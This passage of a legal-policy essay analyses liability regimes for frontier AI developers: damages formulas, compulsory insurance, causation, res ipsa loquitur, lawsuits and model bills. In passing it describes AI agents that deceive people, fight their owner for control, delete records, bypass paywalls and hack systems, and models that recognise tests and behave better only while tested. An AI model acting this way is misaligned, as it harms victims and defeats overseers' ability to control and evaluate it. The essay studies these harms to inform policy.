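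D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages and H is the victims' harm. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed amount of money, and F, a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of conditions on a list of eight that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
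- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 2. If the hospital lost its records because the agent acted by itself and had a wide range of tasks, the developer would owe $50 million × 2², or $200 million. If the agent's deception and resistance to its owner had also contributed, the developer would owe $800 million. If all eight conditions had contributed, it would owe $12.8 billion.

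Hanson wanted to leave judges and juries less discretion, and developers could study the list beforehand. Weil objects, in the interview with Filan, that the list gives every condition equal weight and that several are matters of degree. Both criticisms seem right. The damages Hanson proposes also don't rise as near misses become rarer, so a developer could reduce its bill by preventing near misses. The list also brings back some questions that strict liability was supposed to avoid, because a jury would have to decide whether the owner had been negligent and how far the system's values had changed.

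Under either proposal, victims could receive far more than they lost. Hanson later suggested giving most of the extra money to a much wider group, and Weil would put some of it into a fund for AI safety.

### Compulsory insurance

Hanson and Weil would both require developers to carry liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows why this can help. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm expects to pay only $1,000. If the law makes that person buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, due even if nothing goes wrong.

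If Ramakrishnan's developer had to insure the full $200 billion, a fair premium would be $2 billion with the basic regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime, whose total cost of $400 million would be the same for the developer as for society. Smaller policies would also help. With $10 billion of cover and $5 billion of its own money at stake, the developer would move from the basic regime to the advanced one. A LessWrong post, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes that the most ambitious AI labs carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover. Its author first took Hanson's idea for a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to see it as a modest improvement on such a ban.

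These results assume that the insurer can tell which regime the developer has adopted. If it can't, Shavell shows that compulsory insurance may make matters worse. If a fully insured developer pays the same premium whatever it does, it has no financial reason to spend even $10 million on safety. The insurer would expect this and charge $4 billion. The developer would then release only models worth more than $4 billion to it, but each would have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 1 percent.

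Shavell thinks insurers can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but may struggle to judge how well a power station trains its operators. AI developers' precautions are more like the training. An insurer can confirm that a developer ran a test, but it may not know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

In Weil's scheme, regulators would decide how much insurance each model needed. A developer couldn't deploy a model if it could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself. This is similar to a law requiring developers to demonstrate alignment, but with an insurer instead of a judge assessing the model. The insurer can be more flexible because it can accept a doubtful model for a higher premium.

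A legislature could instead require developers to own a minimum amount of assets. That wouldn't weaken their reasons to take care, but Shavell points out that it would exclude companies able to pay for the expected harm. For example, Ramakrishnan's developer could afford the $200 million of expected harm that remains under the comprehensive regime, but couldn't meet a requirement to own $200 billion.

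### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear companies must insure themselves up to a limit, and they aren't liable for anything beyond it. The Act now also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers. Together, the policy and the contributions provide roughly $16 billion. Victims bear any losses above that unless Congress decides to help them.

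Ramakrishnan and two co-authors suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil rejects it, arguing that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody can write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe. Weil therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or pay an insurer to do so, and thinks a limit on liability makes sense only if the law's purpose is to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters.

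A cap on liability discourages care, just as limited assets do, but bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. Ramakrishnan's developer has $5 billion at stake, so a law that capped its liability at $15 billion and made it insure up to the cap would triple the amount it could lose. Weil's objection is much stronger for a company that could pay $100 billion, because the same cap would excuse it from most of what it owed.

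A shared fund might also lead AI developers to watch each other's safety practices, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But there are fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors, so each would have to contribute far more to reach the same total.

### What insurers were covering in 2026

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced an optional generative AI exclusion for businesses' general liability policies. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the exclusion's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create content or responses, such as text or computer code. The billing firm's agent would probably meet that definition. If the firm's policy contained the exclusion and a court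 found the firm careless, the hospital could collect only from the firm itself.

Another insurer, Berkley, went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it excludes both the use and the development of AI from policies that protect companies' directors and policies that cover professional mistakes. The same article mentions that some insurers may instead cover AI risks for an extra premium, and that customers renewing their policies can influence how widely exclusions spread.

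The insurance market was still unsettled by the autumn. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that insurers were split, with no clear standard, and that many policies didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that AI exclusions were spreading and that most brokers' clients hadn't checked their policies.

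The hospital might do better with its own insurer. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may cover a business that has to stop work because of an AI failure.

These reports are mostly about businesses that use AI, so they don't show what an insurer would charge a frontier developer. But insurers that hesitate to cover an accountant's chatbot are unlikely to offer $200 billion of cover for a frontier model. If a legislature required cover that nobody sold, it would in effect ban the models, which might be its intention but would be a mistake if it only meant to set a price. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for only some uses of AI, and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody will insure.

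### A duty to pay more than one has

If strict liability is a charge, as Fuller reads it, it avoids the impossibility objection only when the developer can afford to pay. A developer that owes $200 billion and has $5 billion can't, so the law requires the impossible of it. That requirement is more clearly impossible to meet than a statute requiring alignment, because a developer might release an aligned model by luck but couldn't raise the other $195 billion that way.

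When a developer owes more than it can pay, the victims suffer most. The developer goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose their investment, but nobody punishes it for failing to pay the rest. Critics of the alignment statute object that it treats developers too harshly, whereas the objection to an unpayable debt is that developers escape most of it and the law promises victims money the developer doesn't have.

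Compulsory insurance could make the duty possible for developers to meet, because they would know before a release whether they had the required cover. Abraham and Sharkey argue more generally, in *Untangling AI Liability*, that the availability of insurance should help determine how much AI liability it is reasonable to impose. That seems sensible for accidents insurers can cover, but insurers are least likely to accept the worst risks. If courts excused developers from liability for harms they couldn't insure, developers wouldn't have to pay for the worst ones.

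Weil's punitive damages address those dangers but bring back the question of fault. Weil suggests that courts require malice or recklessness partly because they use punitive damages to express society's disapproval. He would drop that requirement, making the award more like a price for the risk. But his proposal would have the jury estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have, given what the developer knew or should have known. A trial under strict liability would then include an argument about whether the developer had understood its model as well as it should have, which is very close to the argument in a negligence case.

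A legislature could call the award a "risk charge" instead of "punitive", but a developer that had run every known test would still owe the hospital $1 billion for a disaster that never happened, because it turned out that its agent might have caused one. For the developer, this would be much like a large fine for releasing a misaligned model, except that here the release would have been lawful.

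## What an injured person must still prove

Even a developer with plenty of money pays nothing if the victim can't prove its case. The hospital example has so far assumed that everyone knows what happened. In reality, the hospital's staff might arrive one morning and simply find the records gone. They would have to establish that an AI agent had deleted them, and not a human hacker or their own faulty software, and then work out which company had made the agent. Their lawyers would then face these questions:

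| Question | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer's model cause the loss? | Hospital must prove it | Hospital must prove it |
| Does the law cover this kind of harm? | Hospital must show it | Hospital must show it |
| Does the strict rule cover what the developer was doing? | Doesn't arise | Hospital must show it |
| Was the developer careless? | Hospital must prove it | Doesn't arise |
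| Did the carelessness make the difference? | Hospital must prove it | Doesn't arise |
| How large was the loss? | Hospital must prove it | Hospital must prove it |

Strict liability spares the hospital both questions about carelessness but adds one about the developer's activity.

Nobody fully understands why a model does what it does, and the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin feared that lawsuits over self-driving cars would become expensive arguments about obscure engineering faults. Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is exaggerated. Courts judge a carmaker by its policies, its decisions to release a car and the car's accident record. They also decide whether an employer supervised its staff properly without needing a neurological explanation of an employee's behavior. Ramakrishnan's argument seems right for the first question in the table. The hospital needs records showing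 that the agent connected to its network and sent the commands to delete the files, but it doesn't need to know why.

### Losses the law may not cover

Some victims can prove that a developer's carelessness caused their loss and still have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan points out that existing law gives no claim to a customer defrauded by a carelessly released sales agent, because courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A company would also have no claim if a model kept breaking into its database without damaging anything, even if the company spent heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. Something close to this happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

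It would also be hard to recover damages for several other incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits suing AI companies allege that one agent bypassed a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data, and that another tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities wouldn't help, because it also requires physical harm.

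Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. A 2023 decision by New York's highest court gives this some support. The court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The bank knew, or should have known, that the employee might do so. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely financial. An AI developer has a closer connection to its agent's fraud than the bank had to its employee's, because the developer made the agent rather than just hiring it.

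A legislature could write a strict liability rule that covers financial losses too, but the rule would need a limit. An AI agent that shut down a payment network for a day might cost millions of shops their sales without damaging any property.

### Whether the skipped test mattered

Under negligence, the hospital must prove that the developer was careless, that its agent deleted the records, and that the carelessness caused the deletion. If the careless act was skipping a test, the hospital must show that the test would have saved the records by leading the developer to hold the agent back or add a safeguard.

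Suppose experts agree that the test had a 60 percent chance of revealing the flaw, and that a developer that saw the flaw had a 70 percent chance of fixing it or withholding the agent. The chance that the test would have saved the records is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent. The hospital ordinarily has to show that the test would more likely than not have saved them, so on these figures it loses, even though the developer was careless and its agent did the damage. If the agent could recognise a test and behave better during it, the true chance would be lower still.

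Weil argues that people injured by AI will often lose their cases because models are too opaque for anyone to prove that a missing test caused the harmful behaviour. Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which injured people would not have to prove this.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the customer would have followed the warning. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.

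The main authority is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A naval hospital had told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The case was difficult because the drug might have caused the disease even at the proper dose. Guido Calabresi, by then a federal appeals judge, ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and "a mishap of that very sort did happen", a court or jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

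Under that ruling, the hospital could probably get its case to a jury despite the 42 percent, because the skipped test was meant to catch agents that delete files, which is what this agent did. The ruling wouldn't help if the developer had skipped only a test of whether the agent would assist with biological weapons, because skipping that test wouldn't have made lost records more likely. The ruling also allows a jury to find for the hospital but doesn't require it to, and Ramakrishnan acknowledges that Calabresi's version may be unusually generous to claimants.

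Weil therefore overstates the obstacle, but it remains. A hospital that isn't sure how lenient its judge will be may settle for less or never sue.

Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability could make causation harder to prove in some cases. Judges tend to be lenient about weak evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, partly because juries usually decide both questions in a single verdict. If carelessness no longer mattered, judges might still consider it without saying so, or might dismiss more claims for lack of proof that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan calls the second possibility speculative. A claimant could guard against it by also arguing negligence, but would then have to prove carelessness for that claim.

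### Models that leave no logs

Strict liability doesn't help a victim who can't tell which model was involved. A developer that hosts its model can log what customers do with it, but people who download a model's weights can run it on their own computers and keep no record. If somebody uses such a model to attack a power company, the company may never learn which model it was.

Ramakrishnan warns that this can give a developer a reason to choose the more dangerous way of releasing a model. Suppose a developer expects the following:

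| | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $1 billion attack | 1% | 3% |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $30 million |
| Chance that victims can trace the attack to the model | 90% | 20% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $9 million | $6 million |

The open release is expected to do three times as much harm as the hosted one, but under strict liability it costs the developer $3 million less. Negligence can correct this if juries would excuse the hosted release as reasonable and condemn the open one as reckless. The developer would then expect to pay nothing for the first and $6 million for the second, so it would have a reason to host the model.

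That correction depends on what juries think of open release, which has benefits such as letting independent researchers study the model. The developer pays nothing if juries would excuse both releases, and its expected damages are the same as under strict liability if they would condemn both. Even when negligence works as Ramakrishnan hopes, the developer still expects to pay only $6 million for $30 million of harm.

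Courts could instead require the developer to disprove causation when evidence is missing. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's highest court required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Logs, like a lifeguard, can help prevent an accident and provide evidence of what happened. But judges might hesitate to shift the burden of proof to a developer without a statute, because the hotel had broken a safety law, whereas publishing a model's weights is generally legal.

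Another possibility comes from lawsuits over DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many companies sold it, and the daughters often couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In 1980 the same court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. This would be harder to justify for AI, because AI models differ from one another much more than DES pills did. A developer that built strong safeguards into its model would pay for attacks that people carried out with a more dangerous one.

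### Misuse and modification by others

Even with perfect logs, a court has to decide how far a developer should be liable for other people's choices. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model that sends emails very efficiently helps a criminal spread malicious software to many more computers. The model is a cause of the damage in the ordinary sense, so a strict rule with no exception for misuse would make the developer pay for it.

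In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly trains a developer's model further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Again, there would have been no diagnosis without the original model, so asking whether the model was a cause doesn't help the court choose between the developer and the university. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. Insurance is part of the reason, because general-purpose models have so many possible uses that a developer can't predict what others will make of them. In 2012 California's highest court gave a similar reason for protecting companies whose sound parts end up in other manufacturers' defective products.

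A strict liability rule could instead cover only harmful tendencies that the model had when it left the developer. Whether a tendency was there from the start is sometimes easier to check for software than for a machine. If the university has kept both the original model and its modified version, experts can give each the patient's symptoms a thousand times. If the original is nearly always right and the modified version is usually wrong, the fault is probably the university's. The method works less well for an agent that spent three days on a task, because it may be impossible to recreate everything the agent encountered.

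*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts diagram how each person and system influenced the result, and use the diagram to divide responsibility among developers, those who retrained the model, the businesses using it and individual users. Courts would treat a system's built-in safeguards as evidence of how careful people had been. This could help a court divide a loss, but much of the court's work would be judging carelessness, which strict liability is supposed to avoid.

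Negligence law also limits responsibility for misuse. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers needn't check whether their customers have driving licences. But courts can be stricter about very dangerous things. In 2008 Florida's highest court held that an organisation keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable in negligence if it failed to protect the weights of a dangerous model and a thief used them to kill. Products liability wouldn't apply, because the developer hadn't sold or distributed anything.

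One misuse case already in court is a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the company couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow whose husband died in the attack disputes a further defence that the constitutional protection of free speech covers what ChatGPT wrote (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Even under strict liability, OpenAI could argue that the gunman, not ChatGPT, was responsible for the deaths.

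### What developers and the public learn

Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from testing their models, because the results may help a claimant. Under negligence, the same results may also help the developer by showing that it took care. Strict liability makes evidence of care useless as a defence, so Ramakrishnan thinks it gives developers a stronger reason than negligence does to avoid creating evidence that their models cause harm.

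This argument seems more persuasive for investigations after an accident than for tests before a release. A strictly liable developer that finds and fixes a flaw before release avoids the damages it would otherwise have paid. But suppose a model is already in use, and a $1 million study would show that it caused $50 million of unexplained losses. A strictly liable developer that paid for the study could end up $51 million worse off. Under negligence, a developer that had been careful could expect to lose only the $1 million, so it has less reason to avoid the study. A careless developer has a reason to avoid it under either rule.

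Regulators can order drug companies and carmakers to test their products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan observes that AI developers face no comparable regime, although society depends heavily on them to find out what their models might do.

Lawsuits can also reveal what a company already knows. Someone suing for negligence has to find out which tests the developer ran, who objected to the release and what managers decided. Adam Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward a model's launch to beat Google by one day and "personally overruled" staff who wanted more time for safety testing. A strict liability claim wouldn't require such evidence. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that lawyers' investigations for injured drivers have helped bring about car recalls, and other research suggesting that bad publicity deters companies more than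 damages do.

Strict liability wouldn't end such investigations, because injured people can still use evidence of bad behaviour to win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan also finds something objectionable in giving injured people more to prove so that the public can learn about a company.

### Misbehaviour as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course for models that behave in a clearly flawed way. If a claimant proved such a malfunction, a jury could find for the claimant without any other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. The proposal builds on an old rule called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto someone, a jury may infer carelessness, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows when people are careful.

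The proposal needs a definition of malfunction, and Ramakrishnan offers two. The first covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or deliberate tort if a person did it, and the second covers behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encouraged a child to commit suicide would meet either definition, but one that gave factual information to a lawyer researching AI and suicide probably wouldn't, even if he later used it to harm himself. The hospital's agent seems to meet the first, since a person who knowingly destroyed a stranger's medical records would be committing a crime.

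The rule would also help claimants who can't find an expert witness. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and may still own shares. Outside testing groups depend on those companies for access to new models.

A malfunctioning AI agent is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. Barrels rarely fall when people are careful, but nobody can yet make sure that an AI agent won't misbehave. Suppose one developer in five is careless, and careless developers' agents malfunction three times as often as careful ones'. The chance that a malfunctioning agent came from a careless developer is then (0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or about 43 percent. If carelessness made malfunctions ten times as likely, the chance would be 71 percent. When people know less about preventing malfunctions, care makes less difference, so a malfunction is weaker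 evidence of carelessness.

Ramakrishnan could reply that a malfunction also suggests the developer released the agent despite knowing of a serious risk, which can itself be negligent. That is plausible for a chatbot that encourages suicide, because developers know they must look for that behaviour, but less so for a strange failure that appears once in a hundred million tasks.

Under the stronger version, a careful developer in the hospital case would have to convince a jury that it had been careful, with the hospital's ruined records as evidence against it. The developer could at least document its testing thoroughly, but it couldn't guarantee that its agent would never malfunction, so it couldn't be sure of avoiding the trial.

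### What claimants have pleaded and won

The first major lawsuit over a chatbot built on a general-purpose model was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had had long conversations with one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including claims that treated the chatbot as a product. The company and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

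Causation is also in dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025. OpenAI has defended its testing and alleged that Adam was mentally ill before he used ChatGPT. Under strict liability, his parents would still have to show that he would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently.

Claimants filed seven similar cases against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, and another the next month over a man who killed his mother after a chatbot allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. By October 2026 the campaign group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers had jointly filed a dozen complaints, and Bernard and Hendrix report that a California court was handling many of them together. The group then sued for negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other users' mental health (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

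Other suits concern bad advice or crimes. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes an allegation that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

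The closest thing to a jury test is a case about social media. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded $6 million, and in 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The case shows that jurors can be persuaded that software harmed someone's mental health, although it didn't involve an AI chatbot.

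California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI had tested, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. The state is accusing OpenAI of carelessness, but it seeks penalties and court orders, not compensation for an injured person.

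No court appears to have held an AI developer strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity. In July 2026, Porcaro was still urging courts to do so. A hospital suing today could ask a judge to be the first to apply strict liability this way, but its lawyers would be wise to also gather evidence of carelessness.

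## Liability statutes, and how they fit with rules of conduct

A legislature can make AI developers strictly liable by statute, without waiting for a court to decide whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. It can also regulate their conduct directly, for example by requiring certain tests before release. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. If he is right, strict liability will probably have to come from legislatures.

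Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability influences a company through the damages it may have to pay after an accident, whereas safety regulation sets rules for its conduct beforehand. Shavell thought the choice should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

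### Shavell's comparison applied to frontier AI

Officials are likely to write the wrong rules if a company knows more than they do about the dangers of its activity and the cost of reducing them. A developer knows far more about its own models than any agency does, which is a good reason to prefer liability for accidents like the hospital's. Shavell made an exception for risks that a company doesn't learn about through its normal business and that take special expertise to assess. For example, a government that studies biological weapons may know better than a developer which questions a model should refuse to answer. METR's review of Anthropic also suggests that developers may know little about their own models' worst failures.

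Developers' ability to pay is a reason to favour liability for small accidents and regulation for very large ones. Many frontier developers could pay the hospital $40 million, but Ramakrishnan's developer, with $5 billion, could cover only a fortieth of the damage from a $200 billion catastrophe.

A company may escape a lawsuit if the harm is hard to trace, appears only years later, or is spread thinly over many people. The hospital has a fair chance of tracing its loss if the developer kept logs, but someone harmed by a model that anyone can download may have no chance. Weil accepts that tort law can't deal with political disinformation or very indirect harm. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese companies learn enough from them to get closer to the frontier. If OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and its next system injures people, no court could plausibly make Meta pay for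 the injuries.

One argument for liability is that lawsuits cost money only after an accident, while regulators have to be funded even in years when nothing goes wrong. This argument is strong when officials would otherwise have to supervise millions of people, but weaker for frontier AI, because inspectors would have only a handful of companies to visit.

Shavell's comparison therefore favours liability for accidents like the hospital's and regulation for catastrophes. Shavell expected many dangerous activities to need both, and published a mathematical model of the combination in the same year. In that model, officials can't tell which companies are more dangerous, so they have to set one standard for all, and injured people don't always collect the damages a company owes.

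A simple example shows why the combination can work better than either instrument alone. Suppose there are two developers, and victims manage to collect damages only half the time. Basic testing costs $4 million and full testing costs $12 million. For the developer with the safer model, basic testing prevents $7 million of expected harm and full testing prevents $8 million. For the developer with the more dangerous model, the figures are $20 million and $40 million. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

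| Law | Safer developer | More dangerous developer | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability only | No testing | Full testing | 28 |
| Basic testing required, no liability | Basic testing | Basic testing | 19 |
| Full testing required, no liability | Full testing | Full testing | 24 |
| Basic testing required, plus strict liability | Basic testing | Full testing | 31 |

Under liability alone, the safer developer doesn't test, because spending $4 million would save it only $3.5 million in damages. A rule requiring full testing wastes money on the safer model. Requiring basic testing and keeping liability leads both developers to do the right amount of testing. Officials should therefore require less when they can count on liability, as Shavell also found.

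But if victims could collect only a tenth of the time, liability wouldn't give the more dangerous developer enough reason to do more than basic testing. Officials would then do best to require full testing from everyone. A catastrophe would be similar, because bankruptcy would leave victims with only a small part of what the developer owed them.

Shavell also concluded that complying with a regulation shouldn't automatically protect a company from liability, because the required standard may be too low for an unusually dangerous company. This is a useful test for the AI bills, which differ widely in how they treat developers that comply.

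### A model bill for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill classifies developing, training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, and makes developers strictly liable for the catastrophic harm their models cause.

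A company is a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and controls a frontier model. A frontier model must be able to do tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and to cause a catastrophe. The 10^26 threshold is the same as in California's SB 53, and it is in square brackets so that each state can change it. A developer may not know whether its model could cause a catastrophe, but a developer above the threshold would be wise to assume that it could.

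The definition also covers anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over how it trains, tests or releases models. A parent company that makes those decisions couldn't avoid liability by putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary with no money. An executive with the same authority might be personally liable too.

Harm is catastrophic if it includes:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
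- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The hospital's $40 million loss is far below the property threshold. If the agent destroyed the records of 26 such hospitals within a year, the losses would total $1.04 billion and all of them could claim without proving carelessness. Twenty-five hospitals would not be enough, because the total must exceed $1 billion. A single hospital might still qualify under the last heading, because the bill covers any asset whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on a state's public health.

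The 100 deaths can add up over twelve months and across all of a developer's models, so they don't have to come from one disaster. This weakens the main reason for limiting strict liability to catastrophes, which was to let developers keep offering useful but fallible services such as medical advice. A chatbot with tens of millions of users could give wrong advice that contributes to 100 deaths in a year, even if it saved thousands of other people. The first victim's family also wouldn't know whether they had a claim under the bill until many more people had died.

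If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims can collect full damages from any one of them. Suppose one developer publishes a model, another retrains it, and the result causes $2 billion of harm. If the first pays the victims in full and a court finds the second 80 percent responsible, the first can claim $1.6 billion from the second. If the second is bankrupt, the first bears the whole loss. This rule protects victims better than making each developer pay only its own share.

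The bill exempts everyone else, including cloud companies, universities and businesses that use the model, although they can still be liable under other laws. The billing firm in the hospital case would therefore not be strictly liable for using an ordinary commercial agent. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability.

A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for catastrophic harm caused by any copy or modified version within five years, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Neither the time limit nor the foreseeability requirement applies to developers that keep their weights private. If courts read this clause as a limit on liability, some developers would have a reason to publish their weights, which is more dangerous if they can't recall the copies. A legislature could avoid this by applying the same foreseeability rule to both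 kinds of release.

The bill lists no defences, and it expressly prevents a developer from escaping liability by showing that its model acted unexpectedly. Criminal misuse isn't a defence either. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary published with the bill, cites help with developing a biological weapon as an example of what the bill should cover. More surprisingly, the bill doesn't require insurance. Strict liability under the bill begins at roughly $1 billion of harm and has no upper limit, so for the worst catastrophes the developer would owe more than it could pay.

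Most of the bill reads like a charge on a permitted activity. It doesn't forbid anyone to train or release a model, but a developer that causes a catastrophe must compensate the victims. The state's attorney general may also seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5 million "per violation", with no limit if the harm was to critical infrastructure. Since the bill prohibits no conduct by developers, a "violation" could sensibly mean only causing a catastrophe. On that reading, a developer that ran every known test and paid every victim in full could still face a fine.

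That would turn the charge back into a strict conduct duty, unless the legislature reserved the penalties for developers that refuse to pay, conceal evidence or act carelessly.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, covers less serious harm and treats frontier models as products. The victim must show that the model was defective. To decide this, a court would consider the developer's testing and safety procedures, and whether a person had a "genuine capacity" to understand, direct and override the model. These are questions about conduct, and a jury would consider many of them in a negligence case.

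The companion bill is also harder on developers than negligence in one respect, because following the state of the art doesn't protect a developer whose model fell short of the listed practices. A court could find a model defective because nobody could really understand it, even if nobody knew how to build one that people could understand. To help with missing evidence, the bill requires developers to keep records such as logs and test results for six years. If a developer can't produce them, a court may assume they would have counted against it.

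### Bills about defects and safeguards

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the developer of any AI system, not only of frontier models. It offers four grounds for suing: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. The last is strict in name, since the developer is liable even if it took "all possible care". But a person suing over a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable.

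For the hospital, this mostly puts existing products liability law into a federal statute. If the hospital couldn't identify a safer design, it could rely on another clause, which lets a court infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Whether an agent's deletion of files is that kind of accident is as debatable as whether it proves carelessness.

Two other parts of the bill matter more. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the business using the product can be liable instead. The hospital would be more likely to get its money, but the billing firm could owe $40 million for a defect it had no way to discover. The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the accident happened before. Liability can't influence a decision the developer has already made, and Fuller's King Rex made the same mistake when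 he applied some of his rules retroactively.

The AI LEAD Act follows Shavell's advice on compliance with regulations by letting a court count compliance in the developer's favour but still find the product defective. Breaking a relevant safety rule, however, automatically makes the product defective, which Shavell would have thought too rigid. The bill had not become law by August 2026, when Axios described an act about intimate images as the main federal AI law so far. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another Senate bill with very similar provisions. That bill would also let people recover for financial harm, reputational damage and psychological anguish.

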